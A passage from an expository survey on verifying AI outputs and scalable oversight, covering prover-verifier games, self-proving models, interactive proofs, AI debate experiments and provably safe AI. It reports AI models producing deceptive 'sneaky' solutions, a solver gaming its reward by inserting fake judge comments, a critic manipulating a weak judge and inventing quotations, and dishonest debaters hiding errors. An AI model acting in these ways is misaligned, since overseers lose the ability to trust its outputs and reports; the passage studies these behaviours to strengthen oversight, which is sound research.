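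The verifier was a smaller model than the prover. Each round first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, the prover received the most reward for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and in the "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly. The sneaky solutions gave the verifier harder examples to learn from in the next round.

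Training a prover only to get right answers gave the highest accuracy, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to judge. The game produced solutions that were easier to judge but less often correct, and researchers call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. As the game went on, people got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. Because the same training made the model both clearer when helpful and more deceptive when sneaky, a user has to know which role it is in.

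*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the prover's job between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution to make it easier to check but must keep the same answer. If the second model obeys this rule, rewriting can't turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### A guarantee for the answer in hand

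A model that answers 99.8% of questions correctly gives the user no way to recognise the other 0.2%. The answer key used in training doesn't help, because it doesn't cover new questions. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to prove to a checker that its answer is correct each time someone uses it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also contrasts checking during use with prover–verifier games, which have mainly been used to train models.

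In this definition, a person writes the checker and proves that it is sound, meaning that it accepts any given wrong answer with probability at most s, however much computing power the model has. The model's own performance is still an average over questions. If it convinces the checker on a fraction β of them, it must answer at least a fraction β − s correctly.

They tested this with the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 252 and 198 it is 18, and the certificate is the pair 4 and −5, because

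4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

The checker confirms this equation and that 18 divides both numbers. Any number that divides 252 and 198 must also divide the left side, and therefore 18, so no common divisor is larger than 18. A wrong answer can never pass, so s is zero. If the model answered 9, for instance, it could not supply a certificate, because every integer combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

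A small network learned the task in four ways:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Answers and certificates | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards from the checker | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, certificates and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Out of 1,000 questions, the network in the top row gets about two wrong, and the user can't tell which. The network in the bottom row gets about 14 wrong, but the checker catches all of them. It also rejects about 26 right answers whose certificates are faulty. The less accurate network is therefore safer to use, provided the user can do without an answer 4% of the time.

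The guarantee also holds when the kind of question changes. A network given unfamiliar numbers may fail to produce certificates, but the check still rejects any wrong answer.

Computing greatest common divisors is only a demonstration, since Euclid's algorithm does it quickly without a neural network. Amit and colleagues note that their methods require a separate model for each type of question. Each type also needs a sound checker. In theory, such checkers exist for a very wide class of problems, but the theory assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, so a real model may be unable to produce the proofs.

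### Giving models a computer algebra system

A model can also use mathematical software while it works. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (Snopov and Magai, 2026) tested 15 language models on 133 research-level problems, with and without SageMath, a free computer algebra system. Every model scored higher with SageMath, by 9.7 percentage points on average. Qwen 3.7-Max improved from 42.1% to 69.9%, and GPT-5.5, the best model in the test, from 67.7% to 75.2%. The models with SageMath also got new instructions and access to documentation, so the software may not account for the whole gain.

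Models that used SageMath more didn't necessarily solve more problems. The strongest models typically finished more than half the problems within four rounds, and Snopov and Magai think they mainly used SageMath to verify answers they had already reached. Weaker models often used up their limit of 15 calls. Kimi K2.7 made 1,421 calls in total, many of which failed, and gained only 1.5 points.

The software makes individual calculations more reliable, but it doesn't prove the final answer. One problem asked for a formula for a family of knots numbered by p. GPT-5.5 calculated the cases from p = 2 to p = 6, got 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and conjectured p − 1. Comparing that formula with an answer key can't show whether the model proved it.

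The test also shows that correct answers are still hard to recognise. A symbolic checker based on SymPy accepted 39.2% of the answers. Three language models reviewed the rest and accepted another 747, mostly because they were correct but in a different form. If those verdicts are right, the symbolic checker missed about a third of the correct answers. All three models were also among those being tested, although people reviewed 30% of the cases sent to them.

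### Does the skill carry over?

Companies would like training on checkable problems to improve reasoning where no checker exists. Shao and colleagues had to reward proof-writing and proof-checking directly, which suggests that the improvement may not carry over even within mathematics.

Skill can also vary among problems with the same checker. After extra training on each problem, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of past Olympiad problems in number theory but only 20.3% in combinatorics. Its translator was also much worse at combinatorics, so poor training problems may partly explain the gap.

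Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a small model could check, and people found those solutions easier to judge too. This is encouraging, but the problems were simple and had known answers, so the result may not hold for arguments that nobody can check against an answer key.

Training can also damage unrelated abilities. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a small Llama model trained with a faulty checker fell from 73.9% to 43.9% on a test of school science questions.

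Some researchers train directly on tasks without an answer key, using a language model to mark each response against a list of criteria. In a medical example from the survey, a weak judge became less reliable as training went on. The share of newly credited criteria that the response didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend, but when other judges compared whole responses without the list, they preferred the original model's responses on 78.4% of questions. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the criteria were at fault, a problem that a better judge can't fix.

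## Questioning a solver that knows more than its overseer

A certificate is a single message that the checker accepts or rejects. A checker that can also ask questions the solver can't predict can confirm much more. Computer scientists call such an exchange an *interactive proof*. The test for graph isomorphism worked this way, because the checker didn't reveal which graph it had shuffled.

### The sum-check protocol

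Suppose a solver claims to know the total of a formula over every combination of zeros and ones. Take f(x, y) = x + 2xy and keep only remainders on division by 101. The four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the total is 4. Anyone can add four numbers, but a formula with 100 variables has more than 10^30 values. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990, lets the checker confirm the total by evaluating f only once:

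1. The solver claims that the total is 4.
2. The solver leaves x open, adds up f over y = 0 and y = 1, and sends the result, 4X. The checker confirms that the values of 4X at 0 and 1 add up to 4.
3. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and calculates 4 × 10 = 40. The solver now has to show that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) = 40.
4. The solver sends f(10, Y), which is 10 + 20Y. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1, which are 10 and 30, add up to 40.
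5. The checker picks another random number, say 5. The solver's formula gives 110, which leaves 9. The checker then works out f(10, 5) directly, also gets 9, and accepts.

Suppose the solver claims a total of 5. The checker accepts only messages of the form aX + b, because f contains no higher powers of x or y. The values at 0 and 1 must add up to 5, so the solver can't send 4X. It might send 3X + 1 instead. Two different expressions of this form agree for at most one of the 101 possible numbers, so the checker has at most a 1/101 chance of picking a number that leaves the false claim undetected.

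If the checker picks 10, the solver has to justify a total of 31, when the true total is 40. It can't send 10 + 20Y, so its next message is wrong too, and the checker again has at most a 1/101 chance of picking the one number that hides the error. If it picks any other number, the last comparison with f fails. The checker accepts a false claim with a probability of at most 2/101, or just under 2%, and a larger prime can make this as small as needed.

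The solver must send its polynomial before it learns which number the checker will pick. A solver that knew the checker would pick 10 could send 89X + 59. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, as the false claim requires, and its value at 10 is 40, so the solver could answer truthfully from then on.

The protocol can also prove that a logical formula has no solution. It first turns the formula into a polynomial by replacing "not a" with 1 − a, "a and b" with ab, and "a or b" with a + b − ab. The polynomial equals 1 for each assignment that satisfies the formula and 0 for every other, so its sum over all assignments is the number of solutions. For 100 variables and 400 clauses, the solver sends 100 messages of at most 401 numbers each. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime above 2^100, the overseer accepts a false claim of "no solutions" with a probability below 10^-25. A DRAT proof that the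 formula has no solution could be far too long to store.

### What IP = PSPACE says

IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that have interactive proofs. The checker must run in polynomial time, an honest solver must be able to convince it of any true "yes", and no solver may convince it of a false one except with small probability. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Adi Shamir extended the sum-check method to prove that the two classes are the same. PSPACE contains all of NP and co-NP, as well as questions such as whether a given player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves.

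The theorem protects the checker even from a dishonest solver with unlimited computing power, but an honest solver may have to do an enormous amount of work. In the example with 100 variables, the obvious way to produce the first message is to sum the polynomial over about 6 × 10^29 assignments, and no known method avoids exponential work in every case. Later researchers designed protocols for delegating polynomial-time computations, in which the honest solver's work is also polynomial.

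Questions that depend on human judgement pose another obstacle. The checker in the example had to evaluate f at x = 10, although x was supposed to be 0 or 1. That is possible with a formula, but nobody can ask a person to judge a case that lies at 10 on a scale where 0 means no and 1 means yes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE is false when the computation consults a "black box", which gives answers but can't be inspected. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-solver protocols for some computations of this kind. Most work on AI oversight has added a second solver instead.

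### Two solvers and a judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The systems may choose the same answer, so neither has to defend something false. The proposal relies on the hypothesis that in such a game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie".

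One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose one system, Alice, claims that there are 19 primes up to 64, when there are 18. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and the other system, Bob, chooses the half where her count is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 |
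| 49–64 | 4 | 3 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 0 |
| 57 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check Alice's additions and notice that 57 = 3 × 19. For the primes up to 2^100, a hundred halvings are enough. But the judge needs Bob, because someone who chose halves at random would reach 57 only one time in 64, and would have practically no chance with a range of 2^100. The sum-check protocol needs no opponent because a false total makes the solver's message wrong at almost every number the checker could pick.

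Irving and colleagues show that if both debaters play perfectly, debates with polynomially many statements can settle every question in PSPACE before a polynomial-time judge. If only one debater, Alice, speaks, the judge can settle questions in NP, because one good statement is enough. If her opponent, Bob, may reply, Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply, and each further turn adds another "some statement" or "every reply" condition. Unlike the proof of IP = PSPACE, the argument doesn't evaluate formulas at values other than 0 and 1, such as x = 10, so it still works when the judge is a black box. Like that proof, though, it doesn't limit how much computation the debaters need. To count the primes up to 2^100, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^50 steps.

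They also imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8, Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they continue until they disagree about a single inference. The judge may not understand any of its words, so even that inference may need further explanation.

### Limiting the honest side's work

In doubly-efficient debate, one debater writes out its entire argument, the other disputes a step, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who proposed the method, prove that the honest debater needs to do only slightly more work than it takes to carry out the argument, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

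One version of the protocol allows for disagreement among people. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because its method is flawed. She must state the probability that a person would agree, say 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to several people and compares the result with her figure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem for this version in Lean.

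The drawback is that Alice has to write out every step in a form that a person could check. Alpöge and Claude's prose draft of their proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Bob would have to examine all of it. A recursive debate, like the one about primes, avoids this because Alice fills in only the part that Bob disputes.

But Bob may not know which part to dispute. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and had no solution for it.

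Cole's number, 2^67 − 1, shows how a questioner can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Lucas said the number was composite before anyone knew a factor. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime, splits the possible divisors up to its square root into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob may be certain that exactly one of her ten statements is false and still have only a one in ten chance of picking the right range. Alice then splits the range he picks into ten more. Computers can now factor this number easily, but not a product of two primes with several hundred digits each. Bob could show that such a product is composite with a quick primality test, if the rules let him make his own argument. In other disputes, his reasons for doubting Alice may be as hard for the judge to check as her argument.

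### Asking for probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true and no longer has to find the error. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they continue with that subclaim.

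In the example, Bob can give each range a 10% chance of containing a factor. In simplified form, if Alice picks a range and says that 10% is too high, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, averaging zero, because she doesn't know where the factor is either. Bob can defeat a false argument without finding the flaw because Alice can't find it either.

The theorem shows that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward low with limited extra work, and that an honest Alice can earn a higher reward if her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, its conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong when each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being answered wrongly.

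Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find it effective, and two thirds of them do. One study in six could turn out to be worthless before the conclusion was in doubt, and ρ is 4. A proof, however, fails if any step is false. If it has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the errors could be distributed so that exactly one step is always wrong, which makes ρ equal to 100.

Dividing a proof into halves instead doesn't solve the problem. Each division has a ρ of 2, so it halves the reward guaranteed to an honest Alice. A proof with a million lines takes 20 divisions, which leaves a guarantee of about one part in two million, no better than checking one line at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say mathematical proofs are probably an example of arguments that can't be made stable, and suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest.

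When an honest Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her true claim. This makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because instability doesn't lead it to accept false claims. Bob's work also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims. The bound in the theorem contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is more than a billion for ten subclaims. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by how an earlier version defined stability.

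All these theorems are about idealised debaters and judges. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists what developers would have to show before relying on a real system trained this way: that it has become good at debate, that being good at debate means it is mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that the setting it is used in can tolerate some mistakes.

### Debates about hidden and visible evidence

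Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. Early studies used questions about a story that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% of the time after consultancy with a person. With AI debaters and consultants, the figures were 78% and 80%, not a significant difference.

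Debate has an advantage here because an opponent can quote passages that a dishonest adviser would leave out. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges who got the answer wrong after a debate mostly did so because the debater with the right answer had argued poorly, usually by choosing weak quotes. In consultancy, some judges believed an adviser who argued for the wrong answer without giving any plausible evidence.

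Judges may also do better just because they hear both sides. The "double consultancy" comparison in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) can separate these effects. The judge reads a case for each answer, but neither adviser sees the other's case. If debate does better than this, the debaters' replies to each other must be helping.

With a mathematical question, the judge can see the whole problem and the proposed solution. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and report that when no information is hidden from the judge, debate doesn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

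Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate helps. A strong model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the consultancy version, the strong model defended its solution without a critic. The judge's score averages how well it recognises right solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

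| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Debate compared with consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
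| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The results depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and on whether the judge checked the critic's objections or merely summarised them. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the results, since it is almost the same in the third and fourth rows and debate helped in only one of them. Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the right ones.

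Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one critique gave nearly all of the benefit. The explanation is still tentative because it rests on only five pairs of models. The gain for the larger Qwen pair also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In a follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reports that the three successful pairs also improved on mathematics.

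Very weak judges may do better when models collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge scored 6.3 points higher with this method than with debate, but two stronger judges scored 3.7 and 2.8 points lower.

### When the judge already has an opinion

Irving and colleagues worried that people would come out of a debate believing whatever they had believed before it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this with claims about COVID-19. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Debate helped both people who started with mainstream views and people who started out sceptical.

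Carro and colleagues ran five experiments in which 507 people chose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the statements. By design, about half of the participants began with a mistaken view of the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates, compared with 50% for guessing, while consultancy made no significant difference. When groups combined their answers by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

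Debate gave mixed results with AI judges in the same study. GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both started with much higher scores than the human judges, so debate had less room to help them.

### Training with debate

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method, but most experiments have only tested models that were already trained. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train small Llama models with prover–estimator debate on reading questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. They blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn. But their models often couldn't divide a claim into related subclaims, and the experiment didn't measure obfuscation, so it gives little evidence about whether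 the protocol would work with stronger models.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had more success with mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A Gemini model wrote solutions to competition-style problems and, in a separate role, criticised them. A weaker Gemini model voted eight times on whether each final answer was right. If six votes went to the solver, it earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

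Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, although its rewards kept rising. It had learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but the stability matters more because someone without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

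The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 50 to 150 words. They had told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to object to nearly everything because objections were rewarded more. When they weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

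Another test used the correct answers to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic learned slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when it gave the verdict itself. Knowing the truth was evidently easier than persuading a weak judge of it, which is a problem for the hypothesis that lies are easy to refute.

The judge also ruled only on final answers, so a solution could win with faulty reasoning. A critic who exposed a bad step hadn't shown that the answer was wrong, and the judge might still have to solve the problem to find out. Kenton and colleagues think the most important open question is whether debate training also works on tasks where nobody can look up the right answer.

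## Reasoning that has no formal statement

People also ask AI systems for forecasts, policy advice, research plans and arguments that some other system is safe. No checker like Lean's kernel can accept or reject such an answer. The lack of a decision procedure is not the obstacle, because being able to decide a question and being able to check an answer to it are different things:

| Question | Decision procedure | Certificate for a "yes" |
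| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this number composite? | Yes | Two factors |
| Does this formal statement have a proof? | None can exist | The proof |
| Can White force a win from this position on an n × n chessboard? | Yes | No short one known |
| Does this program run forever? | None can exist | None that covers every such program |

No algorithm can determine, for every formal statement, whether it has a proof, but a kernel can check a proof once somebody supplies one. In chess, a program can determine who wins by working backwards from all the final positions. However, the number of positions grows exponentially with the size of the board, and nobody knows a certificate that would let a reader check the result without doing most of that work.

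Kang and Kim (2026) show in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* that a better solver doesn't change what is decidable. Suppose a learned model proposes proofs, a checker tests them, and the program answers "no proof exists" after a set number of failures. Every "yes" is correct, but the program must wrongly answer "no" for infinitely many provable statements. If it made only finitely many such mistakes, adding a list of them would turn it into a decision procedure for provability, which can't exist.

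No algorithm can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones, but engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe. This distinction is easy to miss when undecidability is applied to AI safety. Alfonseca and colleagues argued from computability theory that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently complex AI will never act unsafely. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* notes that popular summaries took this to mean that complex AI systems must have unintended consequences. If that followed, it would also undermine the established field of formal verification.

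*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any fixed formal system fails to certify some safe behaviours once they are complex enough, and recommends attaching a proof to each output. A proof in the same system can't certify those behaviours either. But an overseer can still refuse every output that comes without a proof, although this means rejecting some safe ones.

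Mathematics has agreed formal statements and sound checkers, which these other fields mostly lack. "The river will flood next year" is clear enough, but nobody can check it until next year. "This research plan is promising" has no agreed meaning. Kang and Kim add that a checker can confirm a calculation from recorded data, but can't confirm that the data and the assumptions represent the world correctly.

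### Is checking easier than producing?

Without a sound checker, people have to use their own judgement, so it matters whether judging work is generally easier than doing it. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed AI debate, thinks it is much easier in almost every field. One of his best examples is computer hardware. Building a good graphics chip takes a great deal of specialised work, but someone who has the chip can run programs on it and measure its speed. Jan Leike similarly argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that confirming a bug reported by a model is much easier than finding it.

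Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Training works best when people agree on what a good answer is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track quality, and answers can be ranked. Fitting 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, a problem AlphaEvolve has worked on, meets all five conditions. Wei also gives examples that don't meet them all. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a diet of bison and broccoli on a population would take years, though anyone can propose one in a moment.

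Wei's law suggests that AI will improve fastest on tasks where people need the least help judging the results. It doesn't predict how good AI will be at policy advice, and it is uncertain how far skill at checkable problems carries over to that.

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth gave a counterexample to the general claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one. It is easy to write a program that halts, but no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program halts. Christiano replied that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. Someone who asks for a program that halts, and receives one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, can reject it and ask for one that more obviously halts. Requiring a certificate likewise makes the solver responsible for providing an answer that can be checked.

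Wentworth worried that a deceptive solver would look for a program that seems obviously right but isn't. He argued that reviewing papers and catching fraud look easy only because nobody expects the checker to catch everything. Christiano answered that other AI systems could point out the flaws, and that he had not seen a security hole that was hard to recognise once someone had explained it. If anyone doubts that a hole is real, whoever found it can demonstrate it by breaking in. Wentworth considered Christiano's experience weak evidence, since people would mostly fail to notice the holes that are hard to recognise.

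Christiano's answer is strong for any single reported flaw, but the overseer can't use it to decide when to stop looking for more. After the overseer fixes every bug the AI systems report, the software may be secure, or the systems may have missed or withheld other bugs.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Christiano about delegating work to AI to the question of how easily work can be checked. He thinks many of the ordinary goods in his house have flaws that buyers never notice. Christiano can still be right that checking is easier than producing, since noticing that a refrigerator is bad is easier than building a better one, but checking may still be too hard to rely on. Wentworth also thinks that much of expertise is knowing what to ask. A customer can see that a program works without thinking to ask whether anyone else will be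 able to modify it.

The dispute matters most for research plans, including plans for making AI safe. An overseer can often test a chip or send back a confusing program. But an error in a research plan may show up only after years of work, and asking for a simpler plan may mean giving up the only one that would succeed.

### Splitting up a recommendation

Some parts of a piece of advice may be checkable even when nobody can check the whole. Suppose a town asks an AI system whether to spend £4 million on a flood barrier that would last 50 years. Each flood would do £6 million of damage without the barrier and none with it. The system puts the chance of a flood at 2% a year, so the barrier would prevent an average of £120,000 of damage a year. After discounting future benefits by 3% a year, the system values 50 years of protection at £3.09 million and recommends against building the barrier.

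| Part | Claim | Available check | What the check can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computation | The benefits are worth £3.09 million | Redo the sum | A cost or benefit missing from the formula |
| Empirical premise | The chance of a flood is 2% a year | Compare it with flood records | A change in the climate or the river |
| Value judgement | Later benefits count for less | Ask whether the town accepts this in other decisions | Whether it should accept it at all |

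The computation is easy to check exactly: £120,000 × (1 − 1.03⁻⁵⁰)/0.03 is £3.09 million. The formula also shows how much the decision depends on the other two parts. With the same discounting, the barrier is worth building if the annual chance of a flood is above 2.6%.

The town's records may not settle whether it is. Suppose they show one flood in the past 50 years. If the true chance were 1% a year, the probability of at least one flood in that time would be about 40%. If it were 4%, the probability of no more than one flood would also be about 40%. So the records are consistent with a yearly chance well below 2.6% or well above it.

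Without discounting, the benefits total £6 million and the barrier is worth building even at 2%. Part of the 3% may reflect what the money could earn elsewhere, which is an empirical question. The rest depends on how much the town cares about people who will live there decades from now. No calculation can settle that, and the AI system should not hide it inside a formula. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on mathematical assurance for AI, treats acceptable levels of risk as the same kind of choice. Her programme includes work on how the people affected could make those choices.

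### Other partial checks

One way to test the 2% figure is to check its other implications. If it also applies to 200 similar towns, they should have about four floods a year between them. Records showing ten a year would be strong evidence against the figure. Records showing four would support it, but this town might still be on lower ground than the others and flood more often.

Checking citations is slower than checking sums because a reader has to confirm that each source exists and supports the claim. Checking a random sample gives a rough idea of the error rate but can miss the errors that matter. If 5 of 100 citations are false, a random check of 20 misses all five about 32% of the time. Starting with the sources that could change the recommendation is better. Even if every citation is accurate, the AI system may have left out studies with contrary findings.

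Asking the same question in different ways can expose an error without any outside information. A 2% chance of flooding each year, independent from year to year, implies an 18% chance of at least one flood in ten years. If the system gives 2% for one year and 40% for ten, its answers are inconsistent. Answers of 5% and 40% would be consistent, but they would still be wrong if the true yearly chance were 2%. Ammann proposes checking consistency instead of correctness for some scientific models, such as those of the climate or the economy, where the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain. This is sensible as long as nobody treats consistency as proof that a model is correct.

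People can eventually check a forecast against its outcome, if the outcome can be verified. Robin Hanson explains in *What Info Is Verifiable?* that people can write insurance contracts and place enforceable bets on whether it rains tomorrow, but not on whether someone feels discouraged. Likewise, they can score a forecast of rain but not a forecast of someone's discouragement.

A common scoring method gives the forecaster a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a flood and 0 for no flood. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the average penalty is

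(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p = q. Forecasters therefore do best by stating the probability they believe.

But scoring forecasts of rare events takes a lot of data. If the true chance of a flood is 4%, a forecaster who says 2% has an average penalty only 0.0004 higher than one who says 4%. This difference would reach twice its standard error after about 1,500 independent yearly forecasts. With 200 towns that means about eight years, and longer in practice because neighbouring towns tend to flood together. Policy advice is even harder to score, because people don't see what would have happened under a policy they didn't choose.

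An AI system can also abstain when its confidence is low. This reduces errors only if the system can identify the questions it would get wrong. A low error rate can be misleading if the system answers mostly easy questions, so users need to know how often it abstains and on which questions.

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan prove that an AI system can't always match human reasoning if it never makes a false claim and people trust it never to make one. An argument like Turing's shows why. Take a program that asks the AI system whether the program will ever stop. If the system answers "it never stops", the program stops. Otherwise the program runs forever. Either definite answer would be false, so a system that is never wrong must abstain. The program then runs forever. A person who trusts the system can work that out, but the system can't say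 so. Few practical questions have this form, so the theorem matters less to most users than whether the system abstains on the questions it would get wrong.

### Proved guarantees about AI systems

Some researchers want to make more of AI safety checkable by a sound checker. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the strongest tool people have for controlling AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Even such a system can't prove something false, and a simple, trusted program can check its proofs. They propose software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification, and hardware that runs only such software. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not operate without a proof of safety.

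*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general design with three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* provides a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

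For example, an AI system might control a pump that fills a tank 100 cm deep, and the safety specification is that the tank never overflows. In the world model, the water level rises by at most 3 cm a minute when the pump is on and never rises when it is off. Once a minute, a small gatekeeper program reads the level and lets the pump run only if the level is 95 cm or less.

The proof uses an *invariant*, a property that every step preserves. Here the invariant is that the level is at most 98 cm. An empty tank satisfies this. If the level is 95 cm or less, a minute of pumping brings it to 98 cm at most. If it is higher, the pump is off and the level can't rise. So the tank never overflows, no matter how long the system runs or what requests the AI system sends.

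Passing tests gives much weaker evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That estimate is generous, because a car that averages three failures per million miles would still have a 5% chance of a perfect record over that distance. They add that the record might stop being a good guide if other drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars.

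### A proof is only as good as its model

The proof about the tank doesn't cover rain, a stuck gauge or a plumber who fits a stronger pump. Andrew Dickson makes this objection to the whole approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), because proofs apply to systems of symbols and AI systems act in a world that nobody can describe completely. His example is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures in its software, but had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for around 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

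Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave three replies. One is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and it is useful because people can examine an explicit assumption, but the assumption may still be wrong.

Another reply is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a proved guarantee for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls over long periods of use. Even if ε is one in a million per minute, the bound for a full year is only 59%.

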